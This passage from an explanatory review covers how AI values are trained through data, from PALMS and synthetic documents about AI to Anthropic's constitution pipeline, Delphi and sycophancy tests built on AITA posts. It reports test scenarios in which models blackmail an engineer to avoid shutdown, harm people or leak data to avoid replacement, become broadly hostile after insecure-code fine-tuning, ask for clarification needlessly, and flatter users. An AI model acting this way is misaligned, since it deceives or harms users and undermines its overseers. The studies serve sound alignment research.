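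Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart in the training set, so the model wasn't simply repeating its training examples. Solaiman and Dennison speculate that so few examples had such a large effect because the model drew on pretraining text that already expressed similar values. If so, training on the 80 answers mostly selected among values the model had already learned. The two researchers also point out that the method may then work less well for cultures that are rare in the pretraining text.

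Solaiman and Dennison also looked at which words the models most often associated with different groups. The original models linked women with motherhood, anatomy and a slur. The retrained ones produced "independent", but also "tomboy". For Jewish people, retraining replaced derogatory words with "intelligence", which is also a stereotype. For Muslims, the largest retrained model's top word was "heterosexual", while smaller ones still produced words about terrorism. Solaiman and Dennison report these as new or remaining biases. They also acknowledge that they wrote the positions from a US perspective, influenced by US law and industry priorities, and tested only US English.

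### From answers to documents

PALMS trained the model on example answers. Many later projects also train on synthetic documents, such as articles and stories, that describe how an AI system behaves and why. One reason is that models have already been trained on a lot of text about AI, including science fiction in which machines deceive people or refuse to be switched off. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, suspect that a model falls back on expectations learned from such text when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. In one of their test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

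In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much this kind of text matters by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They measured behaviour with 4,174 questions, each giving an AI a choice between an aligned action, which its developers would want, and a misaligned one. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own goals and hide this from evaluators.

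Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. For each of the 2,671 questions in the "article" group, other models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar choice and took the aligned action, and about as many in which it took the misaligned one. They took the form of news reports, research papers, lectures and film plots. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training:

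| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The synthetic documents made up only about 1 percent of the training text. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, perhaps because the synthetic documents often show an AI considering the misaligned action and deciding against it. Training text with almost nothing about AI contains few examples of such a choice.

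The effect persisted after ordinary post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model whose training data included text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary web text. Surprisingly, the model whose training data included text about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a behaviour more easily if the earlier training data described it often.

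Developers wouldn't necessarily have to restart pretraining to use this method. After post-training, a model trained on the aligned documents throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for a model trained on about a tenth as much of this text at the very end of pretraining. The documents reduced average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. Some of that loss could be chance, since the researchers trained each version only once.

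### What happened when OpenAI tried the same documents

Each question in this test required only a choice between two options. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested whether the effect extended to more realistic behaviour, using a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. They then gave all three the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

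On the questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In ordinary chats, the copies trained on documents about aligned and misaligned AI mostly behaved alike. The copy trained on documents about misaligned AI did better on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. The three copies showed no overall difference on tasks in which the model had to act on its own, such as impossible coding problems that can prompt cheating.

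Training on either kind of document gave chat results at least as good as training on neither. OpenAI suggests that exposure to text about alignment may have mattered more than how the fictional AIs behaved. It also says that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the documents might work better earlier in training. For now, the large effect that Tice and colleagues found applies to questions that closely resemble the documents. Even their textbook questions had the same format and were written by the same model, so they only partly tested whether the effect generalizes.

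### Documents compared with question-and-answer pairs

Concern for animals is a useful value for this kind of experiment because standard assistant training hardly addresses it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could already answer questions. One received about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports, that presented animal welfare as part of good decision-making. The other received a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

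The researchers then asked each copy 26 questions about subjects such as farming, wildlife and research. Another model graded the answers on up to 13 criteria, including whether they acknowledged evidence that animals feel pain. Finally, the researchers trained both copies on ordinary instruction-following examples and asked the questions again.

| Ordinary examples added afterwards | Score after documents | Score after question-and-answer pairs |
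|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' big early advantage disappeared after 5,000 ordinary examples. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge this in their abstract, but claim in their list of contributions that the gains survive later fine-tuning.

Even the documents' early advantage may have little to do with their format. They were far longer, and the pairs trained the model only on the answers, so the copy trained on documents learned from 27 times as many tokens about compassion (5.12 million versus 0.19 million). A further experiment made a fairer comparison, between the animal documents and documents about urban density from the same pipeline. The model scored 55.7 percent after training on the animal documents and 44.8 percent after training on the urban ones. The animal documents also made the model more compassionate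 towards people, whom they never mentioned, and this effect survived later training.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh point to the order of training to explain why the documents' advantage lasted in one study and faded in the other. They added documents to a model that was already an assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues added them before the model became one. The amount of text could matter just as much, since even the smallest amount of aligned documents used in *Alignment Pretraining* was about 500 million tokens.

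### An assistant that comments from the start

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added comments in the desired assistant's voice to ordinary training text. They gave a model a constitution and the beginning of a web page, and the model wrote a short first-person reflection on the page, citing the principles that applied. If the page were Dana's thread, the model might write after the line about the concert, "I would want to ask Tom before sending someone else into his home."

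The researchers added such reflections to about 10 percent of documents. Half of the annotated text came from documents a classifier had rated harmful, and half from harmless ones. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55 percent of the training text. One model of 3 billion parameters was trained on them throughout its 500 billion tokens of training, another only at the end, and others never. All were then trained on the same 300,000 example conversations, in which the assistant spoke in a similar voice.

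The model trained on reflections from the start followed the constitution more closely. On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, it chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model trained on them only at the end. It also ranked truthfulness and justice as its highest values, while the models without early reflections put learning and creativity first. Reflections at the end were enough for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

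These results make early training look more important than *Alignment Pretraining* did. But Minder and colleagues also trained smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and their advantage on dilemmas was only about 4 points. The researchers take the greater advantage at the larger size as a sign that the method will help even larger models more. Two sizes can't establish a trend, and the larger was tiny by the standards of 2026. They measured the models' choices on dilemmas from the probabilities given to each option, because the models often refused or hedged when answering freely.

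The early reflections improved the dilemma results mainly when post-training used the same voice. When the researchers replaced the post-training conversations in that voice with ordinary answers to the same prompts, most of the benefit disappeared. They call the link between the early persona and the later assistant "persona binding".

The researchers then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples to see which effects would last after training on a different subject. All the models became less aligned, but those with early reflections still did better on values than the others. The models also became much less resistant to jailbreaks, and the success rate of one set of attacks rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data prevented most of the damage.

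### How Anthropic turns a constitution into training data

In January 2026, Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude, a document its staff had previously called the "soul" doc (Axios, *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026). It is separate from the 2023 experiment in which members of the public voted on principles. *Claude's new constitution* explains that Anthropic uses the text at several stages of training and that Claude itself writes much of the training data based on it. This data includes conversations in which the constitution might be relevant and texts that help Claude learn it.

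To make training documents, Kutasov and colleagues say they first ask Claude for about a hundred document types, then for several subtypes of each, such as a French podcast that is sceptical about AI progress. Claude drafts several documents for each subtype, and a fresh copy of Claude reviews and rewrites them with access to the constitution. Some documents should criticise the constitution, because real discussion of it would. The documents shouldn't invent facts about the world, name real experts or use very common surnames.

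The researchers tested the results with a fictional office scenario in which the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Training on a large set of constitution documents and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the share of runs in which the model resorted to blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. Many of the stories showed an AI handling ordinary difficult conversations and described its reasoning, but the stories weren't about blackmail. In another comparison, the blackmail rate kept falling as the researchers increased the data to 350 million tokens.

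The benefit also lasted through reinforcement learning, at least in a smaller Claude model that Kutasov and colleagues trained in settings meant to reduce harmful behaviour. That was an easier test than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's later training contained no safety material.

### Why the reasons matter

Before relying on documents, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on about 10,000 transcripts of situations like those in the test, in which the assistant had a chance to do something unethical and didn't take it. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the responses also explained why the action would be wrong, misbehaviour fell to about 3 percent, and with more data of this kind it fell to about 1 percent.

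Training on three million tokens of conversations in which a user asks for advice about a dilemma worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. In these conversations, the assistant gives advice but takes no action. Dana might ask, for instance, whether she could tell Tom that she had fed the cat herself. The most important step in producing the data was a final rewrite, in which Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the model still misbehaved in 19 percent of cases.

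Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, offer an explanation of why reasons help. Examples of good behaviour usually fit several different values, and a model can learn the wrong one. To demonstrate this, they wrote two sets of documents about an assistant that preferred certain cheeses, in one set because they were affordable and in the other because they were American. They trained a separate Llama model on each set, then trained both on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie, for example.

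The two models learned different values from identical conversations. One came to prefer affordable art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

The researchers then used the method to discourage models from harming people or leaking data to avoid replacement. Training one Qwen model on documents explaining why a model should accept replacement, and then on examples of good answers, reduced such behaviour from 68 to 5 percent. Training on examples with written reasoning but no documents reduced it only to 48 percent. In a newer Qwen model, the behaviour fell from 54 percent to 7 percent with the documents and to 14 percent without them. With enough examples that included reasoning, the newer model did about as well without the documents.

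Li and colleagues also compared three ways of writing the specification. They began with five bare rules, then added either explanations of the values behind them or more detailed rules of about the same total length. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but the explanations were better at stopping the model from using its own safety rules as an excuse for harm. The older Qwen model did this in 20 percent of cases with bare rules, 12 percent with more detailed rules and 2 percent with explanations.

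### What other laboratories report

OpenAI's Model Spec serves a similar purpose to Anthropic's constitution. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call it a "north star" for the company's systems and describe tests of how well models follow it. In another post, OpenAI reports that mixing a small share of training on beneficial traits into ordinary reinforcement learning improved behaviour well beyond the situations in the data. The experiment used no synthetic documents beforehand.

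A Google DeepMind team found documents harder to use. Its paper, *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about desired traits, on example conversations showing those traits, or on both. The conversations improved behaviour on all four safety tests, and the documents on most of them. But the team spent many weeks on unsuccessful document training, which often damaged the model's general abilities. Early models could list the traits when asked but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

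The team eventually got better results with a fuller description of the traits, which explained how to balance them and when not to apply them. They didn't test that change separately from the others, so its contribution is unclear.

### The authors and their helpers

A few people at one company usually choose the target values. Solaiman and Dennison openly acknowledged their US perspective, and OpenAI says that society needs to deliberate over which values AI systems should have. Publishing a constitution lets outsiders see and criticise the choice, which they can't easily do with the values in a web crawl, but it doesn't give them a say in it. The technique also works for any developer, whatever values they choose. Li and colleagues' two cheese models show how easily one can attach a political outlook to innocent-looking examples.

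The values of the model that writes the documents also affect the training data, and they are harder to inspect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave the same instructions to three models and trained on each one's documents. Training on documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7 percent on animal welfare, compared with 38.4 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3 percent for Grok-4-Fast. The researchers suggest that Gemini wrote better training data, but the same model also graded the answers, so the gap may partly reflect bias toward its own way of discussing animals. The researchers had not yet compared its grades with those of human experts.

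Anthropic has a similar difficulty, because Claude both writes and corrects the text that trains later versions of Claude. Kutasov and colleagues chose Sonnet 4 for some of this work because the more capable Opus 4 was more prone to the behaviour they wanted to remove. Selecting examples with Anthropic's preference model gave worse results than a simple check for misbehaviour, apparently because the model judged such situations poorly. Reviewing each answer against a written constitution helps, as the fall from 19 to 1 percent shows. But if Claude misreads a principle, the copy of Claude that reviews the answer may well misread it the same way.

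Synthetic documents can also teach false facts. The animal-welfare templates included a made-up claim that Berkeley research had found empathy for non-human beings in AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest. They also named an institution, picked at random from a list, as having confirmed the finding. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that appeals to authority worked especially well. A developer who uses them may make a model more compassionate but also teach it that nonexistent research is real. Anthropic's ban on invented facts addresses this, although Anthropic still uses fictional discussions of its constitution.

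### Gaps in the situations, and tests that hide them

People who write training data can cover only the situations they think of. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all its safety examples were chats in which the model had no tools, such as email access. Kutasov and colleagues now believe that this gap largely caused the blackmail. Simply adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations was a partial remedy. The model improved faster on the test scenarios, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations.

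A test written by the same people or model that wrote the training data is likely to have the same gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on scenarios that resembled the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases can make a problem harder to detect without solving it, so they prefer to improve test results with data that looks nothing like the test. This is a better standard, but they still chose their datasets partly by their test results, and the company that trained the models also designed the tests.

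### Lessons nobody meant to teach

A dataset can teach a model the wrong behavior even when every example in it is reasonable. Google DeepMind's team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous, so they wrote many conversations in which it did. The model began asking for clarification all the time, even when someone asked, "What is 1+1?"

The same thing could happen with Dana's case. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 conversations about quarrels in which both sides have a point, and the assistant avoids blame in all of them. A model that avoids blame only in such quarrels would predict these replies as well as a model that never blames anyone, so the training loss can't steer the model towards the intended rule.

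Now add 200 conversations in which one person has plainly done wrong, such as emptying a neighbour's bank account, and the assistant says so. A model that ignores the facts can do no better than to avoid blame five times in six, which gives it an average loss of:

−(5/6) log(5/6) − (1/6) log(1/6) = 0.45

A model that tells the two kinds of case apart with 99 percent confidence has a loss of only 0.01, so training now strongly favours it. Google's team did something similar by mixing their authored conversations with ordinary training examples. Training on the authored conversations, which never included tools, had also sometimes made the model worse at using tools, and the mixing helped with this second unintended effect.

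The team also built a program that searches a dataset for patterns that occur too often. It found that the assistant opened by validating the user's feelings in more than 20 percent of the conversations. The team suspected that this habit would encourage the model to agree with people's delusions, but removing those conversations made no clear difference on a test of that behavior. It did reduce the share of the model's replies that opened with validation, from 26 to 20 percent. A safety test can therefore miss a change in style that users would notice.

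Narrow data can have much worse effects. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. This wider change did not appear when the requests in the training data gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a computer security class. The purpose behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself, which fits what Li and colleagues found with cheese.

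Tice and colleagues found that their documents about aligned AI did not protect a model from this effect. They consider the best defences so far to be those applied during the fine-tuning. In one, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that explicitly asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks.

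## Can situations come from social networks and judgments from chosen people?

A developer can use a forum's real situations without relying on its self-selected commenters, by paying other people to judge them.

Delphi, a model that answers everyday moral questions, is the best-known system built this way. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues described the first version in *Delphi* (2021) and published fuller results in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). Delphi answers that "killing a bear" is wrong but that "killing a bear to save a child" is okay.

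Delphi's developers trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million items they compiled from existing datasets. Almost 90% come from Social Chemistry, a dataset by Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020, *Social Chemistry 101*).

| Dataset | Items in the Norm Bank | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Rules of thumb inspired by one-line situations |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action |
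| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Social media posts, marked for offensiveness |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Short scenarios with a clear-cut answer |

All four datasets took at least some of their material from Reddit, directly or through one another, but paid workers supplied the judgments.

### From a forum title to a rule of thumb

Forbes and colleagues collected 104,000 situations, about 60 percent of them from Reddit. About 32,000 were titles of posts on r/confessions, a forum where people admit to things, and 30,000 were titles from AITA. The rest were 30,000 sentences from a collection of simple stories and 12,000 headlines from the advice column Dear Abby. The researchers removed the opening "AITA for" from the AITA titles and ignored the forum's votes.

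They then showed each situation to a paid worker, who wrote between one and five rules of thumb inspired by it. Each rule had to combine an action with a judgment, as in "It's rude to run the blender at 5am", and make sense without the situation. They asked workers to explain what society expects, as if to a five-year-old. The workers wrote 292,000 rules, averaging ten words each.

Suppose Dana had titled her post "AITA for going to a concert after promising to feed my neighbour's cat?" The worker would see only the words after "AITA for", and might write "It's wrong to break a promise" and "It's okay to want a weekend off". The worker would not learn that Dana paid a teenager to feed the cat, or that she told Tom afterwards.

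In a second task, workers separated each rule into its action and its judgment and labelled both. They rated how good or bad the rule said the action was, even if they disagreed with the rule. They also estimated how many people would agree with it, which let them record that a rule was controversial.

The rules often give only one side of a question. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) reused the AITA part of the dataset and found that many situations had few rules, most of which supported the same judgment. It had to create opposing rules by replacing the judgment words.

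### How 292,000 rules became 1.5 million items

Jiang and colleagues used templates to turn each rule into several training items. From "It's wrong to break a promise", they could make the action "breaking a promise" with the label "bad", the same action with Dana's situation added, and the question "Should I break a promise?" They could also give Delphi the rule as a statement to accept and a reversed version to reject. Each rule produced about five items on average, so the Norm Bank's 1.7 million items represent far fewer separate human judgments.

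The labels also describe the action in the rule, which may differ from what the forum user did. In Dana's case, a worker judged promise-breaking in general, but nobody judged whether Dana had behaved badly. The training data doesn't appear to include the workers' estimates of how many people would agree with each rule, so Delphi has little information about whether a rule is almost universally accepted or hotly disputed.

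### How well Delphi predicts the judgments

The team started with a version of T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google language model, that had already been trained on common-sense questions. They trained it to answer each item with a short judgment and one of three classes: good, bad or discretionary (up to the person).

On items kept out of training, Jiang and colleagues report the following accuracy:

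| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 92.8% |
| GPT-3 with example answers in the prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-4 without examples | 79.5% |
| GPT-3.5 without examples | 79.4% |
| GPT-3 without examples | 60.2% |

This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of training on the Norm Bank. A few example answers raised GPT-3's score by more than 22 percentage points, so a large part of its original deficit came from a lack of guidance about what kind of answer the test required. GPT-4 was given no examples. It was also the newest model tested, and it dates from 2023, so the results don't show whether Delphi would still have an advantage over 2026 assistants.

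The scoring may also have been lenient. The 92.8 percent figure comes from crowdworkers' evaluations of 1,000 of Delphi's answers. According to the article's methods section, they judged whether each answer was plausible, and several different answers to the same question can be plausible.

Delphi reached most of its accuracy with a small fraction of its data. Training on 0.1 percent of the data, or fewer than 2,000 items, gave an accuracy of 86.9 percent, and training on all of it gave 93.2 percent on the same measure. Many of the other items were rewordings of the same rules, and the underlying model had probably learned most common norms from its earlier training. A developer on a small budget might do better to pay for a few thousand varied judgments than to multiply existing ones with templates.

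Another experiment suggests that variety matters more than volume. Delphi reached 87.1 percent after training only on simple actions such as "speaking", and 89.7 percent after training on a set one-seventh the size that also included actions with context, such as "speaking loudly in a library".

### Whose judgments these are

Jiang and colleagues had no direct access to the workers who made the original datasets, so they relied on the earlier papers' descriptions of them. They conclude that the judgments came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. The projects behind these datasets mostly took whoever was available on a crowdwork site, so they replaced Reddit's commenters with another narrow group.

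Delphi correctly treats kissing on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam. But it calls eating with the left hand in India "normal", although many people there consider it unclean.

To measure social bias, the team combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to produce 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 percent of them. The rate was highest, at 6.1 percent, for groups defined by wealth or class, and zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation.

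When the statements were phrased as rights that people *should* have, Delphi rejected only 0.2 percent of them. So some of the original errors may have come from Delphi treating a statement about rights as a description of the world, where many poor people do lack property. But Delphi still failed to affirm some rights for homeless people and people from North Korea. The test also covers only basic rights in simple sentences, so it would miss most of the subtler ways a model can treat groups differently.

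### The argument for learning from many people

Jiang and colleagues call their approach bottom-up because Delphi learns from judgments about particular cases. A top-down approach would start from general principles, such as "do not lie". They chose the bottom-up approach partly because they think AI systems struggle to apply abstract rules when the rules conflict, as when a lie would spare someone's feelings. They also chose it because they think researchers who choose the principles impose more of their own values than researchers who collect other people's judgments.

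They trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for moral principles in the patterns of people's judgments about cases. They accept that a project like theirs can't be completely neutral.

The second argument has some merit, since no researcher wrote the 292,000 rules. But researchers decided that workers should describe society's expectations, that each rule should be general, and that the forum's own votes should not count. Jiang and colleagues also included Social Bias Frames specifically to counter prejudice in the other data. This was a decision about values, though it may have been a good one. Researchers make fewer such choices when they collect judgments than when they write the rules themselves, but the remaining choices are harder to notice.

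### Does a one-line situation contain enough?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the whole task of predicting moral judgments from text, with the first version of Delphi as their main example. They argue in part that a short snippet leaves out the context people need to judge an action. Nobody can say in advance which missing details would matter. They cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper.

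They also point out that a snippet may not show what kind of question someone is asking. Delphi's answer that it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy is health advice. Its answer is "you shouldn't" both when a pregnant woman asks about drinking coffee and when a Mormon does, although the first answer concerns health and the second a religious rule.

Lourie and colleagues provide some evidence on how much the task changes when a situation is shortened. Their ANECDOTES dataset kept the full AITA stories and the commenters' verdicts. For the DILEMMAS dataset, they extracted short descriptions of actions from the titles of those stories and paired them at random. For each of 10,000 pairs, five paid workers chose the less ethical action. In one pair, all five thought that telling a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in a library was worse than putting parsley on a roommate's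 eggs.

The same kind of model did far better on the short actions. The table gives macro F1, on which higher is better:

| Predictor | DILEMMAS | ANECDOTES |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts only | 0.643 | 0.192 |
| RoBERTa with Dirichlet | 0.783 | 0.302 |
| People | 0.804 | 0.490 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.846 | 0.707 |

On the DILEMMAS, even a model that only counted words did better than chance. Some verbs are strong clues. For example, 132 of the 180 uses of "lying" were in the less ethical action.

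The comparison supports Lourie and colleagues' view that the full stories are hard mainly because they are hard to follow, but doesn't prove it, because the datasets differ in other ways. The DILEMMAS have two possible answers and the ANECDOTES have five. The judges also differed, since the researchers selected the DILEMMAS workers partly for their agreement with one another. And a random pair often puts a serious wrong next to a trivial one. To isolate the effect of the story, a researcher could pay the same workers to judge both the full posts and their titles.

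Still, Delphi's high accuracy comes from the easier kind of task. A one-line situation is quick to read and judge, but it leaves out the details that people disagree about in a case like Dana's.

### Can an average judgment tell people what to do?

Talat and colleagues also reject the idea that combining many opinions produces a moral standard. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can be close to the truth because the ox has a weight that someone can check, but moral questions have no such measurement. Most people in parts of Europe hold prejudiced views about Roma people, and a model trained on a sample of that majority could learn to repeat them. Past majorities defended slavery, and societies changed their minds because some people dissented. Talat and colleagues call a model that turns existing opinions into rules "populism without democracy", since the people it judges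 can't argue with it.

Their most important objection is about the difference between descriptive and prescriptive data. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi's answers only describe what people think. But when someone asks about breaking a promise, Delphi's answer is "it's wrong", which is a judgment about what the person should do. The first paper also called the Norm Bank a "moral textbook" for machines, and textbooks are normally meant to teach the right answers. Talat and colleagues add that no one is clearly responsible for such an answer. The worker who wrote a rule about promises never saw Dana's question and can't correct the answer she gets.

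An output such as "Most of the American crowdworkers we asked would call this wrong" would meet part of this objection. It is a factual claim that someone could check, and Dana could still disagree with the crowdworkers. But a developer would need many judgments of the same case to make such claims reliably, and the Norm Bank mostly has single rules. The objection about responsibility would remain if a company used the claim to decide how its assistant behaves.

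### Adding principles to the crowd's judgments

In the 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues answer that people's moral systems have important similarities as well as differences. They cite research in law, anthropology and psychology that found norms shared across many societies. This is a reasonable reply to the view that morality is purely personal, but Talat and colleagues' main point was that people must be able to contest moral rules, including widely shared ones.

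The article also proposes combining the crowd's judgments with principles. Rawls later argued that moral theory must use principles and judgments about cases to correct each other. Jiang and colleagues tested two ways of doing this.

For the first, they selected 78,131 questions people had typed into Delphi's public demonstration, many of them about gender, race, religion or nationality. At least three workers looked at each question with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. Adding these judgments to the training data reduced the share of human-rights statements the model rejected from 1.3 to 0.7 percent. The researchers' principles influenced only which questions the workers saw, and the answers still came from a crowd. Seeing Delphi's answer first may also have made workers more likely to accept it.

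The second method, Delphi-Hybrid, uses explicit rules based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality, including rules against killing, deceiving and causing pain. It works in four steps:

1. The system splits the user's question into parts and rephrases it.
2. Delphi judges the original question, the rephrasings and the parts, while the rules give their own judgments.
3. The system marks pairs of judgments that contradict each other.
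4. It finds the set of judgments with the highest total score, then takes a majority vote within that set.

The score in the last step is:

score = weights of the judgments kept + number of contradictory pairs that are not both kept

Delphi's judgment of the whole question has a weight of 3, while each rule and each judgment of a part has a weight of 1. For example, Delphi might wrongly label "performing genocide if it creates jobs" acceptable but label "performing genocide" wrong, and four rules might also forbid the act. If we ignore the rephrasings and assume that each of these five objections contradicts the acceptance, the score is the total weight of the judgments kept plus 1 for each contradiction removed. Keeping all six judgments scores 3 + 5 + 0 = 8, while dropping the acceptance scores 5 + 5 = 10, so the system drops it and judges the act wrong. With only two objections, keeping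 everything would score 5 and dropping the acceptance would score 4, so the system would keep the acceptance at this step.

In effect, one of Delphi's judgments of a whole question counts as much as three rules. The researchers chose these weights because they worked well on development data. In doing so, they also decided how far principles may overrule the crowd, the kind of decision that the bottom-up approach was supposed to leave to other people.

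Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7 percent more accurate than Delphi on difficult questions from the public demonstration and 2 percent less accurate on the Norm Bank. It also lets a developer trace which rules affected an answer. The correct answers to the difficult questions were the majority verdicts of five annotators, so the experiment can show that rules help a model predict a crowd's judgments, but not that they correct the crowd's mistakes. The human-rights test is better suited to detecting such corrections because its standard comes from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

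### Forum verdicts as a test of assistants

Researchers can also keep both the full post and the forum's verdict and use them to test a finished assistant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, did this to study sycophancy, AI models' tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. They gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts in which AITA had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, 51 percent of the models' responses described the poster as not at fault.

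The researchers then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants read a conflict based on AITA and imagined being the person whom the forum had blamed. In another, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In both, chance decided whether the AI's answers were sycophantic. The table shows the effect of sycophantic answers on seven-point scales:

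| Participant's view | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| I would try to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Participants also rated the sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in quality, so preference data collected from users may favor sycophancy. If Dana rates two replies about her own quarrel, she may prefer the one that excuses her, and a reward model trained on such ratings will learn to excuse people. AITA's commenters usually have no personal stake in the quarrel, so despite their biases, their judgments can reveal sycophancy that users' own ratings would hide or make worse.

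### What the verdict can and cannot measure

The 51 percent figure needs a comparison with posts whose authors the forum cleared. These three invented models show why:

| Model | Clears authors the forum blamed | Clears authors the forum cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the user | 51% | 95% |
| Guesses | 51% | 51% |
| Always blames the user | 0% | 0% |

A test that uses only the first group can't distinguish favouritism from guessing, and a model that blames everyone would get a perfect score. Training an assistant to do well on this test might make it needlessly harsh instead of flattering.

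The human baseline is also misleading. Cheng and colleagues put it at zero because they selected posts that the forum had condemned. But 30 percent of commenters in Dana's thread defended her, so a random commenter would have had a 30 percent chance of failing the test. Cheng and colleagues say their cases have a clear consensus, whereas *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) treats AITA posts as typically having no clear consensus and no single correct judgment. A post's official verdict doesn't show whether commenters agreed, because it depends on the top comment. Counting the commenters on each side, as Lourie and colleagues did, would let researchers limit the test to posts where nearly everyone agreed.

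Tone can distort the results too. Some tests of sycophancy count signs such as emotional validation and indirect wording. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reworded human replies to AITA posts to sound more open to the other person's view while preserving their conclusions, and the replies' sycophancy scores rose. A reply to Dana that begins "I can see why you wanted to go" could raise an assistant's score even if it goes on to say that she let Tom down. Cheng and colleagues' main measure is less affected by tone because it counts only explicit approval or disapproval of what the user did.

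An AITA verdict is therefore reasonable evidence of how a forum's readers, many of them American, respond to one person's account of a conflict. Over many posts of both kinds, verdicts can show whether an assistant is more lenient than those readers. A verdict can't establish who was in the wrong, partly because the readers never heard from Tom. It also can't show how people in another country would judge Dana, or whether a verdict would help her more than advice on making amends.

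Researchers can test for favouritism without relying on the forum's opinion. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) argues that the clearest sign of excessive accommodation is a model that sides with both people in the same conflict. A researcher could describe the quarrel once as Dana and once as Tom, keeping the facts the same because two one-sided accounts could justify different verdicts. If the assistant tells each of them that the other was wrong, at least one of its answers must be mistaken. An assistant that always blamed Dana would pass even if that was unfair, so the test can detect inconsistency but can't replace a judgment about the case.

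## What does a model absorb from social network content, and does later curated training remove it?

Developers who pretrain on social network data usually follow it with curated post-training, which they may expect to correct what the model learned from the forums. This assumes that social content changes a model, that curated training changes its answers, and that curated training removes the earlier tendency. The evidence for removal is much the weakest. An assistant might answer Dana politely because it has no tendency to mock people like her, or only because post-training taught it to be polite when someone asks for advice. If it still has the tendency, an unusual prompt or further training could bring the mockery back.

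### Training on popular posts

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on viral posts causes a lasting decline in language models. They took four small instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and continued pretraining them on posts from X.

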